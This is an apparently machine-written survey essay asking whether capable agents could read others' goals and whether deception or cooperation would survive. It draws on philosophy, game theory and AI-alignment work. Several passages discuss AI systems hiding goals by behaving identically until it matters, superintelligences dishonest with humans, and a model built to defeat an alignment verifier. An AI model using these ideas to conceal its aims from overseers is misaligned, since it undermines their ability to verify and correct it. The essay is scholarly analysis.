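# Could a sufficiently capable agent read any other agent's goals, and would deception or cooperation survive it?

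## The argument that greater modelling ability would expose every hidden intention

It helps to know what other agents want, whether they are people, animals, firms or computer programs. Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. A driver uses it to guess that a pedestrian who glances up the road and leans forward is about to cross. Computer scientists and people who study games more often speak of *opponent modelling*, which means building a predictive model of another player from its observed play, its code or prior knowledge. Both can produce a *goal model*, a representation of an agent's aims and how it trades them off that is good enough to predict its choices in new situations.

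People differ in how well they model others, and machines may come to differ from people much more. Some writers on artificial intelligence and decision theory therefore hope that an agent good enough at modelling others could work out what any of them wanted, so that lies about intentions would fail and cooperation would be to agents' advantage. The premise that there is a fact about what an agent wants comes from the philosophy of mind, and the claim about cooperation comes from game theory. Here the *modeller* is the agent that infers goals, and the *target* is the agent whose goals it tries to infer. *Deception* means causing another agent to hold a false belief, here mostly about one's own goals or plans, to one's own advantage.

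### The six steps

Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. An agent's internal state fixes its goals.
2. That state leaves traces in the agent's conduct, its code or its internals.
3. A capable enough modeller can recover the goals from the traces.
4. So less capable agents cannot deceive it.
5. Agents that cannot deceive do better by cooperating.
6. So cooperation is stable.

This argument is a reconstruction. The writers who come closest to making it assert some of its steps, and a few of them reject its conclusion for any deal in which one party is human.

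Step 1, on what fixes an agent's goals, resembles a thought experiment in *Radical Interpretation* by the philosopher David Lewis (1974). The paper describes an observer who has every physical fact about a man, Karl, but starts out knowing nothing of his beliefs, desires or language. Lewis presupposed that the physical facts determine what Karl believes and wants, so a "mighty knower" who understood how they constrain attitudes could work out the attitudes from the facts. Two of the constraints bear most directly on desires. Under the Rationalization Principle, the knower ascribes beliefs and desires that make Karl's actual behaviour the best available option by expected utility, which is the value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Different combinations of belief and desire can meet this condition. A man who drains a glass may want water and think the glass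 holds water, or want to die and think it holds poison. The Principle of Charity narrows the options by requiring the knower to ascribe, roughly, the beliefs and values we would have had with Karl's history.

Lewis's theory gives the argument less support than it needs. His physical facts include Karl's past and whatever light, sound and chemicals reach Karl from outside, so a snapshot of the inside of Karl's head might not be enough. Lewis also accepted that when no interpretation fits perfectly, several compromises may do equally well, and gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. He refused to believe that two substantially different interpretations could both fit every constraint perfectly, but he offered this as a credo, without proof. Edward Elliott defends the theory in *Radical Misinterpretation*, arguing that many common objections rest on misunderstandings.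 Others hold that there can never be a unique correct way to determine what a person means and believes, a view that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* discusses through the work of W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson. If they are right, a modeller could have all the evidence there is and still find no single goal to recover. This may matter less in practice, because someone who wants to know whether Karl will repay a loan can use either of two interpretations if both give the same forecast about the loan.

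Recovering goals from traces is a separate problem, and Lewis said he was not offering a practical method. His knower has all the physical facts and unlimited time, while an actual modeller has only a sample of the facts and limited time. Lewis also made an exception for liars. The knower may infer Karl's beliefs from what Karl is disposed to say, unless Karl has some special reason for deception or secrecy. The knower therefore needs to understand something of Karl's motives before taking his words at face value. One procedure Lewis considered handles this by guessing the attitudes, interpreting the speech, revising the guess, and repeating until nothing changes.

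The word "traces" also covers kinds of evidence that differ greatly in value. An agent's code or internals may contain everything that will drive its later behaviour, though perhaps in a form that nobody can interpret. Its conduct shows only what it has had occasion to do so far. An agent can therefore hide its goals by *pooling*, which means behaving exactly as an agent with different goals would, so that an observer cannot tell the two apart. For example, a shop assistant who plans to rob the till on the one night the owner is away will have the same work record as an honest colleague until that night. A cleverer owner with only that record could not tell them apart either. A goal is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if enough of that data would distinguish it from every alternative, and the thief's goal is not identifiable from the work record.

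The closest published argument for the claim that lesser agents cannot deceive a capable modeller is in *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The argument covers false beliefs of every kind, not hidden goals in particular. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine developers who try to make an AI believe that the Earth is flat. Training on a dataset of flat-Earth writing might convince a weak system. A stronger system would still discover the curvature from the way ships drop below the horizon, the lengths of shadows or the orbits of the planets, because a false belief conflicts with so much else that a good predictor has to get right. They think developers are unlikely to instil such a belief in a strong system with anything like present tools, but they do not call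 it impossible in principle.

The analogy weakens when the hidden fact is a goal. Nobody can remove the evidence of curvature from the shadows, but an agent controls much of the evidence about its own goals and may be able to avoid acting on a goal until it matters. Being hard to deceive also doesn't make a modeller quick to believe the truth. It could avoid being fooled by believing nobody, and honest parties would then gain nothing from dealing with it. Forethought, a research organisation, expects in *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* that people will by default struggle to communicate credibly with advanced AI systems, partly because people routinely lie to such systems when testing them.

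### "Sufficiently capable" and "any other agent"

A good deal turns on these two phrases. Write R(m, t) for "modeller m can read the goals of target t". The claim that sufficient capability exposes any agent could then mean either of two things:

- ∀t ∃m R(m, t): every target has some possible modeller that can read it.
- ∃m ∀t R(m, t): some possible modeller can read every target.

Suppose that agents stand on an endless ladder of ability and that each can read all the agents below it and no others. Every agent can then be read by some agent above it, but none can read its equals or superiors, so none can read everyone. A bigger problem for the argument is that no two agents on the ladder can read *each other*. If cooperation requires that neither side can deceive the other, no agents on the ladder can cooperate. Whether real agents resemble these is a separate question, close to the one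 philosophers disputed in the 1960s about whether one agent can always predict another.

The phrase "sufficiently capable" can also make the claim unfalsifiable, if every failure is taken to show only that the modeller was not capable enough. A testable version has to specify the modeller's resources, such as computing power, time, observations of the target and access to its internals. One resource cannot always replace another. For example, no amount of computing power makes up for the observations missing when a target pools, meaning that it behaves the same way whatever its goals.

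"Any other agent" includes agents that know about the modeller and adjust their behaviour in response, agents as capable as the modeller, and agents whose goals are confused or still changing. A parent who can always tell when a four-year-old is lying has not shown that they could read agents like these.

### Predicting, knowing a goal and relying on someone

The argument conflates three things. The first is predicting what an agent will do in some situation. The second is knowing its goal, which means knowing what it is trying to bring about, including in situations that have not come up yet. The third is having grounds to rely on it, which means having good reason to expect it to do its part once another agent has made itself vulnerable to it.

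The sale of a used car shows how these differ. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page of their supplement. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. The price is $8,000, and only the seller knows whether the car works. At that price, the buyer gains on average only if the chance that the car works is above 80 per cent.

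The buyer can predict, almost with certainty, that the seller will say the car runs well. Honest and dishonest sellers both say so, so the prediction doesn't help the buyer tell which kind this seller is. Suppose a friend who works at the lot tells the buyer that this seller cares only about commission. The buyer now has a fairly complete goal model and a reason for caution, but still can't tell whether this car works or what discount the seller will try first. Then the seller puts a full refund into a contract that the local courts enforce. This is a *commitment*, which means the seller has bound itself in advance to a course of action in a way the other side can rely on. The buyer now has grounds to go ahead, and would have them even without any idea of what the seller wanted.

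The three are connected. A buyer who could predict what the seller would do when cheating was profitable would not need a contract to decide whether to buy. But that prediction is the hardest to check beforehand, because a seller who plans to cheat has good reason to look reliable until then.

### Two games

Game theorists study cooperation through simplified situations in which each outcome has a numerical payoff. The best known is the *Prisoner's Dilemma*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) reports that the game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, each with a chance to go free by testifying against the other. Each player either cooperates (stays silent, in the story) or defects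 (testifies). In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are conventionally labelled T = 5 for the temptation to defect alone, R = 3 for the reward of mutual cooperation, P = 1 for the punishment of mutual defection and S = 0 for the "sucker" who cooperates alone. Any numbers with T > R > P > S give the same dilemma. By defecting, Row gets 5 instead of 3 if Column cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if Column defects. Defecting is therefore better for Row whatever Column does. The same holds for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

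Mutual defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. A player can't do better by using a *mixed strategy*, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If Row cooperates with probability p and Column with probability q, Row's average payoff is 1 + 4q − p − pq, which falls as p rises, whatever the value of q. Mixed strategies matter more in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a player who picks each move at random with probability one third gives a modeller nothing to exploit. The modeller could know that player's goal and strategy completely and still be unable to predict the next move.

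Standard game theory already assumes that each player knows how the other values the outcomes, though in the Prisoner's Dilemma a player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defecting is better. Two players who model each other's goals perfectly still defect. If anything, a player who firmly predicts that the other will cooperate has more reason to defect, because defecting would then yield 5.

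Prediction works differently in the *trust game*, where one player decides whether to rely on another, who can then honour or abuse that trust. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the modeller's listed first.

| | Target would honour | Target would abuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Modeller relies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Modeller declines** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A target with these payoffs will betray the modeller's trust, because it gets 5 for betrayal and 3 for honouring it. A modeller who knows this declines, and both get 1. Here too, accurate knowledge of a goal prevents a bargain that would have suited both sides. Now suppose that some targets care enough about their word to value a successful betrayal at only 2. They would honour the trust, but other targets will make the same promises. A modeller who cannot tell them apart should rely on a target only if it thinks the chance of honour is above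 one in three, because only then does its average return exceed the 1 it gets by declining. If it can tell them apart, it relies on the honest ones and gets 3 each time. The ability to expose hidden goals therefore does support cooperation in this setting, provided some targets are trustworthy.

### From exposure to cooperation

The case for the last two steps must explain why exposure would lead even agents that do not value keeping their word to cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that two superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human, could each read the other's mind closely enough to verify how it makes decisions, and then cooperate only with a partner that would do the same. Researchers have built simple programs that do this by reading each other's code. Against such a partner, cooperation earns 3, while defection earns 1 instead of 5 because the partner would foresee it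 and defect too.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think that people could take part in such bargains, because humans cannot look at a young AI and work out how the superintelligence it grows into will decide, and so cannot make their own side of a bargain depend on that decision. They compare such an AI to a car seller who is honest with mechanics and dishonest with anyone who looks gullible. Only half of the six-step argument then holds. A modeller that sees through everyone has no need to fear deception, but its own honesty depends on whether the other side can see through it.

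The blogger Scott Alexander described a more thorough kind of bargain in an essay quoted on the *Values handshakes* page of LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips, another into thumbtacks, and both can foresee that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war between them. Fighting would waste resources and might leave the winner vulnerable to a third party. They could instead both rewrite themselves as a single successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix, which would leave no separate party to go back on the deal. However, Alexander limits this option to superintelligences that trust each other, whereas trust is supposed to be the conclusion of the six-step argument.

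Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk examined these hopes in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022). Clifton grants that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with broad abilities at or above the human level, might let counterparts inspect copies of them, or build a shared successor to carry out a treaty. But uncertainty about the other side's strength or resolve is only one cause of fights that leave everyone worse off. Another is the inability to commit. A country that expects a neighbour to become much stronger may attack now, even if it knows the neighbour's present aims are peaceful, because the neighbour can't commit to staying peaceful. Rational agents can also miscoordinate, as when each commits to a demand before learning of the other's commitment, and the two demands are incompatible. Better goal models help most with the uncertainty, but Clifton suggests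 that the only way to learn how willing a complex civilisation is to fight might be to run resource-intensive simulations of it. A partial improvement in the ability to commit could even do harm, by making agents more willing to issue threats and commit to carrying them out.

Cooperation can be stable without mind-reading. In comments on a draft of Flood's report, John Nash pointed out that if the Prisoner's Dilemma repeats with no fixed end, players can sustain cooperation by each cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for good. Let d be the probability that another round follows. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − d) on average, while defecting at once is worth 5 + d/(1 − d), so cooperation does at least as well whenever d is 1/2 or more. In this *cooperative equilibrium*, the players cooperate although each could gain in the short run by defecting. It requires each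 player to see what the other did last time and to expect to meet it again. A player who becomes strong enough to ignore retaliation loses this incentive to cooperate, as if the current round were the last.

If stability in step 6 means equilibrium, it depends on how all the agents respond to one another, so one agent's ability cannot secure it alone. *Position: Solipsistic Superintelligence Is Unlikely to Be Cooperative* (2026) makes this case against the assumption that a very capable problem-solver would automatically be cooperative. Such a system learns from a static world. Other agents adapt to it once it is deployed among them, and the harder it exploits the patterns it has learned, the faster those patterns disappear. A model of a target's goals based on its past behaviour could fail in the same way if the target noticed how the modeller was using it.

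## Whether one agent can always predict another, from the 1960s to 2001 and since

An agent that notices another is using its past behaviour to predict it can work out what the predictor expects and deliberately do something else. In the 1960s the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that such an agent would defeat even a predictor with complete information. The dispute that followed was about how much calculation each side could do. Economists later found a related problem among players who learn about each other from repeated play.

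### Scriven's avoider

*An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) starts from predictions that defeat themselves. If an insurer refuses to cover a driver because of a bad record, the driver can infer that the insurer expects another crash, and may then drive carefully enough to avoid one. A predictor can usually prevent this by keeping its predictions secret.

Scriven argued that a prediction might fail even if the predictor keeps it secret. A target that knows what information the predictor has and can do the same calculation can work out the prediction itself. It will want to do the opposite if it values surprising the predictor more than the difference between its best and worst options. For example, a commuter might value the fast road at 10, the slow road at 7 and surprising the predictor at 5. If the predictor expects the fast road, the commuter takes the slow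 one, which is then worth 12 rather than 7. If the predictor expects the slow road, the commuter takes the fast one, which is then worth 15 rather than 10.

To prove this, suppose the predictor's information correctly implies that the target will choose option *a*. The target has the same information and enough time to draw the same conclusion before choosing. It therefore knows that the predictor expects *a*, and it picks something else, which makes the conclusion false. So the information implies either a false prediction or none.

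Reversing its prediction does not help the predictor, because the target copies the final prediction, however many reversals came before it. Scriven used an experiment to answer another objection, that someone who knew everything about a person would make a prediction the person could not help fulfilling. A predictor announces a guess about whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and Scriven turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of them matched is less than one in a thousand, so Scriven has almost certainly defied at least one prediction that full knowledge would have produced.

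He did allow the predictor some ways to win. An agent with *n* options can escape at most *n* − 1 predictors, because if *n* predictors each name a different option, one of them must be right. A predictor can also succeed by using data that the target doesn't know the predictor has. Scriven advised saving this advantage until a great deal was at stake, since using it would probably reveal it.

The predictor may know that the target wants above all to prove it wrong, and still be unable to predict which option the target will choose. If Scriven was right, then, complete knowledge of an agent's goals does not guarantee that its choices can be predicted. The argument applies only to agents that want to avoid prediction. A borrower who plans to disappear with the money has a reason to behave like Scriven's target, but one who intends to repay would like the lender to foresee it.

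### How much calculation each side can do

David Lewis, who later devised the thought experiment about Karl, and Jane Shelby Richardson replied in 1966 with *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. They called the target the *avoider* and argued that the proof rested on a premise Scriven had not noticed.

The predictor's failure would be interesting only if no better predictor could have succeeded. So the predictor needs perfect knowledge of the data and laws, and it must calculate without error and be able to do enough calculation to finish. The avoider needs the same things to be sure of copying the prediction. Both can have perfect knowledge and make no mistakes, but the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven had assumed that some pair of amounts would let both finish. Lewis and Richardson called this the *Compatibility Premise*.

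They drew two diagrams, each with the avoider's available calculation on the horizontal axis and the predictor's on the vertical axis. One region contained the points where the predictor could finish its calculation, and another the points where the avoider could. In the diagram where the premise is true, the regions overlap in the upper right, where both agents have plenty of calculation available. In the other diagram the regions do not overlap, so at every point at least one agent cannot finish.

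A toy case shows how the regions could fail to meet. Suppose each side has to go through every step the other takes and then take one more. With *p* steps for the predictor and *a* for the avoider, the predictor finishes only if p ≥ a + 1, and the avoider only if a ≥ p + 1. No pair of numbers satisfies both. An avoider with 1,000 steps loses to a predictor with 1,001, which in turn loses to an avoider with 1,002. If both have 1,000, neither finishes. In general there are four possibilities:

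| | Avoider finishes | Avoider runs out |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor finishes** | The avoider copies the prediction and breaks it; this requires the Compatibility Premise | The prediction comes true |
| **Predictor runs out** | The predictor can only guess, and the avoider can copy the guess and break it | One side's guess against the other's |

Lewis and Richardson said they could find no reason to accept the premise and had a convincing reason to reject it, because it led to Scriven's conclusion. They did not calculate what real predictors and avoiders would need, but they had a point, at least in a deterministic world. In such a world, a predictor that has the right data and laws, makes no mistakes and finishes its calculation should get a true answer, but an avoider that also finished would make that answer false.

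They thought that ordinary language made the premise easy to miss. Two claims are true when taken separately:

- For every avoider, some possible predictor can do enough calculation to predict it.
- For every predictor, some possible avoider can do enough calculation to escape it.

Even together, these two claims do not show that each side can do enough to succeed against the other. Scriven needed a single avoider that no possible predictor could predict, and the claims do not show that one exists. His comparison with Gödel's theorem does not show this either. According to the theorem, however much one strengthens certain formal systems, each stronger system still contains some formula it cannot prove. By analogy, each improved predictor would still face some choice it could not predict, but a better predictor might predict that choice.

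Lewis and Richardson agreed that an avoider would be unpredictable if it could calculate without limit and put off choosing until it had finished. But a predictor could be unlimited too. If either agent finished and stopped, the other could also finish, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So if the premise is false, both must calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson accepted that an avoider's limit could be as high as anyone liked, but not that endless calculation was possible even in principle.

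On Lewis and Richardson's account, every target has some modeller that can predict it, but no modeller can predict every target. Their account also favours the side with more computing power, however much each side has. If an AI system had far more computing power than a person, it could predict the person's choice while the person was still trying to reconstruct the prediction. It would have no such advantage over an agent with equal computing power, and it could fail against a more powerful agent that wanted to avoid being predicted.

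### Predictors inside and outside the world

More computing power helps the predictor only if the avoider has to work out the prediction for itself. If the avoider is told the prediction, even a very simple avoider can make it false. Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* describes a device with a red light and a green light. Someone enters a prediction of which light it will turn on, and it turns on the other one. Dorst supposes that the predictor knows all the laws of nature and the complete state of a deterministic universe at some past moment, and can calculate without limit. It still can't enter a correct prediction, because entering any prediction makes the device do the opposite. Philosophers call this the *paradox of predictability*.

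A predictor outside the universe avoids this problem because nothing inside can respond to its predictions. Suppose the predictor inside finds that any answer it gives the device will be wrong, so it feeds in "red" by default. The outsider can foresee both that answer and the green light that follows. The insider could foresee the green light too, and could write "green" on a slip of paper that never reaches the device. But it can't make a correct prediction that reaches the device in time.

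This seriously restricts a modeller that wants to use its predictions. A lender who turns down an applicant has revealed a forecast, and so has a general who moves troops to meet an expected attack. The modeller could wait until the target no longer had time to react, but a forecast that arrives a moment before the act is not much use to a lender.

Dorst notes that the paradox parallels Alan Turing's proof that no computer program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used it to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite. According to Dorst, Victor Gijsbers argued in 2021 that this parallel bears on how to resolve the paradox. Dorst prefers a solution based on what laws of nature are, and rejects one that relies on the laws being impossible to compute, because the paradox also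 arises in universes where they can be computed.

Turing proved that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it stops or runs forever. For any one program, one of those answers is still correct, and a person can often prove which.

### What Rice's theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to every property of a program's input and output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has it.

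"Defects against some partner" is one such property. A checker that could always detect it could also determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. For any program Q, we can write a program Z that runs Q to the end, discards the result, and then defects against everyone. Z defects if Q stops and never defects if Q runs forever, so the checker's verdict on Z would reveal whether Q stops.

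*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies this argument to AI. If a verifier could take the code of any AI model and return a verdict of "aligned" or "misaligned", someone could write a model that reproduces its own code, runs the verifier on it, and does the opposite of what the verdict implies. This model is a software version of Scriven's avoider. It works because the verifier has to give an answer for every model, including ones that contain the verifier.

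Rice's theorem still allows some questions about an agent's behaviour to be answered. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which uses the theorem to argue that nobody can verify alignment in general, notes that it concerns behaviour over all inputs, independently of a program's internal description. An analyst might still prove that one particular agent never defects. An analyst could also limit the question to a fixed set of inputs and a fixed running time, then run the agent on all of them. If the input consists of 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 1,048,576 cases, which a computer can get through easily. With 300 such facts, there are more cases than atoms in the observable universe, so a question may be impossible to answer in practice even if Rice's theorem doesn't rule out an answer.

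Developers can also build an agent so that others can check it. They might attach a proof of whatever property a partner cares about, or write the agent in a restricted language in which every program stops. Stopping is not enough by itself if inputs can be of any length, since a checker that ran the agent on every input would never finish. The theorem applies to whether an agent would ever act on some goal, but not to whether its internals contain a representation of that goal, because the latter is a question about the agent's internal description.

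### Learning an opponent's strategy from play

Most agents have to predict each other from past behavior, because they have neither the other's code nor a complete physical description of it. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave a condition under which this is possible. They considered players who play the same game with each other repeatedly. Each player is *Bayesian*, which means that it starts with a probability for each strategy the other might be using, revises these probabilities as it sees more moves, and chooses whatever is best given its current beliefs. The starting probabilities are called its *prior*. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player's prior gives any positive probability to the strategy the other is really using, the players learn to predict each other and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. They called this condition a *grain of truth*.

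Even a small initial probability on the opponent's true strategy can grow quickly. Suppose that strategy fixes every move, and a player gives it a probability of one in a thousand and otherwise assumes that the opponent is tossing a coin. Each move the player sees doubles the odds in favour of the true strategy. After ten moves the odds are about even, and after twenty they are about a thousand to one.

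*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a case in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where the condition holds. Each player believes the other will cooperate until some round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. That round could be the first or any later one, or it might never come. The best response is to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever. This is one of the strategies each player considers possible, so each player's beliefs give some probability to what the other actually does. The players end up either cooperating forever or, after some finite time, defecting forever. But if they also consider tit for tat possible, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the strategies they consider, and the condition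 is no longer guaranteed to hold.

The economist John Nachbar argued from 1997 on that this kind of failure is typical. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each believes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability and tries to learn it. Unless a player's estimate is exactly at the break-even point, one side is the better choice and the player shows it for certain, so as the estimate changes, the player switches between certain heads and certain tails. Neither player is using a fixed probability, so each has ruled out what the other is doing.

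Adding the missing strategies to the players' beliefs doesn't obviously help, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). If one player adds the other's actual strategy to the list it considers, its beliefs change, and so does its own best response. The other player's list may not include that new response. If the other player adds it, that player's best response changes too, and the process repeats. To avoid this cycle, the players need a list that already contains the best responses to beliefs about everything on it.

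Nachbar proved that in games such as matching pennies, no list of strategies can meet four conditions that seem reasonable. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) summarise the conditions in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. First, the players learn to predict each other. Second, simple changes to a strategy on the list, such as swapping the names of the actions, give another strategy on the list. Third, for each randomised strategy on the list, the list also contains a deterministic one that always takes an action to which the randomised one gives at least some minimum probability. Fourth, each player can find an almost best response on the list. The theorem does not cover games in which one action is always at least as good as the others, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

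### Matching pennies with private prizes

In 2001, Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* described games in which no learning method works for both players, so cleverer priors or a non-Bayesian method would not always avoid the problem Nachbar found.

In ordinary matching pennies the loser pays a dollar. The only equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time at random. Neither knows which side the other will show, but each knows the probabilities, and Foster and Young count that as good prediction. They then replaced the dollar with different prizes:

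| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows heads** | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a coke |
| **A shows tails** | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milk shake |

The players meet once a day. Their tastes stay the same, but neither knows how much the other likes ice cream or minds paying for a milk shake. Suppose for now that they care only about the current day.

After ten days in which B has mostly alternated, A might expect B to show tails on the eleventh. A wants to match, so A will certainly show tails. But if B is good at predicting A, B will expect this and show heads to avoid a match, making A's prediction wrong. Likewise, at least one prediction will be wrong whenever the two predictions lead both players to a definite choice. For both to predict well, at least one must be choosing at random, and the other must have the probabilities about right.

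A rational player chooses at random only if both options are worth exactly the same to it. Suppose the record so far leads B to think that A will show heads with probability 0.127. B is then indifferent only if

0.127 × u(buy cone) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink coke) + 0.873 × u(buy shake),

where u is the value B puts on each outcome. There is no reason why B's tastes should satisfy this equation. If B values the coke at 1.2, the chips at 1 and either purchase at −1, B is indifferent only when it thinks the probability of heads is exactly 10/21. B's forecast depends on its initial beliefs and the record of play, and after ten days there are only finitely many records it could have seen. If chance has drawn B's tastes from a continuous range, the probability that they fit any of those forecasts exactly is zero. The same goes for every other day. So every day at least one of the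 players is predicting badly.

James Jordan had used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who ignore the future, and Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead. Their theorem starts from any finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires each player to use all its actions with some probability. Before play begins, each payoff shifts by a small random amount, drawn independently from a continuous range. The players know the range and the probabilities but see only their own payoffs. They then play forever, observing every action. Both are perfectly rational, and each may discount the future at any rate. If the range is small enough, then for almost every draw of the payoffs, the probability is one that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play does not come close to equilibrium.

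Here, a player "learns" to predict its opponent if its average error goes to zero over time. The error on each round is the squared difference between the probabilities the player forecast and those the opponent actually used. A player that learns can therefore keep making mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

The proof is harder when players plan ahead, because patient players might settle into complicated patterns with no randomness. To handle this, Foster and Young supposed that both players predict well for a long stretch. Since one player's gain is very nearly the other's loss, and either can get close to zero by tossing a coin, neither can expect to gain much. If one were then almost certain to choose a particular action, the other would foresee it and gain more than that. So both must randomise throughout the stretch. A player will do so only if choosing the first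 action every time is worth exactly as much as choosing the second every time. If the stretch is long enough, the payoffs have zero probability of making the two equal.

A corollary covers every finite game, with any number of players, if the payoffs include normally distributed random noise. Its conclusion is weaker, because prediction fails with some positive probability but not necessarily with certainty. The noise can be of any size, so there is always some chance that it turns the game into something like matching pennies.

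The main theorem holds only under certain conditions. It assumes that players see only actions, so it does not cover a modeller that can inspect the other's code. It also assumes that players don't know each other's payoffs. In the version with a dollar prize they do know them, and Foster and Young found no conflict there between rationality and prediction. Hidden goals are therefore part of what makes prediction impossible here, and a modeller that could learn them another way would not face the same obstacle. The theorem also requires exact rationality. When the changes to the payoffs are small, two players who were content to do almost as well as possible could toss coins every day, predict each other's probabilities perfectly and lose very little.

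The theorem also allows for one player predicting the other well, as a much stronger modeller might. An outsider may also find regularities that the players miss. For example, if each player responds to how often the other has shown heads so far, the long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium, even though the players keep mispredicting each other from day to day.

### Making mutual prediction consistent

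Leike and colleagues constructed a set of strategies large enough to satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition. They used a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that a program can query about whether a given program, on a given input, will output 1 with a probability greater than some number *p*. The program being predicted may also query the oracle, so the oracle's answers must account for their own effects.

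The oracle can answer consistently even about Scriven's avoider, because the definition allows it to answer at random when the true probability is exactly *p*. A program can ask the oracle whether the program will output 1 with a probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so the random answer is allowed. The oracle then gives only the odds of each output, without predicting which one will appear.

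Leike and colleagues used such an oracle to construct a set that includes every strategy an ordinary computer can carry out. The set also includes the best responses of Bayesian agents whose beliefs range over the whole set. They note that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is trying to predict. The oracle lets agents of equal power include each other in their beliefs. No computer can calculate the oracle's answers exactly, but a program can approximate at least one such oracle ever more closely, though there is no way to determine how close it has got.

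Even with a grain of truth, Bayesian agents may play badly if they don't know what game they are in. In Leike and colleagues' example from matching pennies, one player repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always shows heads. The second player wins only a third of the time and could do better by switching to tails. It never tries this because it started out believing that any departure from its routine would very probably lead to zero reward forever. Agents avoid this mistake if they explore more. For example, an agent can pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, act for a while as if it were true, and then pick again. Leike and colleagues proved that agents of this kind approach equilibrium even in games they don't know.

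They had not fully proved the result for the known repeated games that Kalai and Lehrer studied. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, did so in 2025 and explained how the construction avoids the earlier impossibility results. It does not pair each randomised strategy with a deterministic one, which is a feature on Nachbar's list. Foster and Young's argument does not apply because the set of strategies is countable, which rules out arbitrary real-number changes to the payoffs. The oracle can also adjust the players' exact beliefs so that two actions are worth precisely the same. In the game with private prizes, this would mean adjusting the 0.127 until B was indifferent.

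This works only if all the players use the *same* oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people in general. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, approached the problem by having agents predict themselves as well as everything else. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own choice as separate. An *embedded* agent has beliefs about a whole universe that includes itself, so its own actions can be evidence about what similar agents will do. In standard game theory, two identical copies playing the Prisoner's Dilemma should both defect. An embedded agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it compares a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. This cooperation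 depends on the agents being alike and would not extend to a partner that reasoned quite differently.

Such agents need a grain of truth as well. Meulemans and colleagues proved that if they have one, and always believe there is some chance they will take each action available to them, they approach a kind of equilibrium in which each does the best it can given its beliefs, including those about how its choices correlate with others' choices. To supply the grain of truth, they extended reflective oracles to embedded agents and devised an alternative, the *Reflective Universal Inductor*. This predictor averages over all the universes that programs of a certain kind could generate, where the programs may consult the predictor itself. They proved that a consistent version exists. However, every agent that uses it must start from the same prior, whereas agents with a reflective oracle can start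 from different ones. The inductor also limits how many times an agent can consult it for each action, and therefore how many steps ahead the agent can plan.

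## Readable intentions as a basis for cooperation, and how well people read them, 1984 to 2006

Meulemans and colleagues' agents cooperate with copies of themselves because each treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. People rarely deal with copies of themselves, but in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that self-interested people could still cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, as long as each could tell fairly well how the other was disposed to act.

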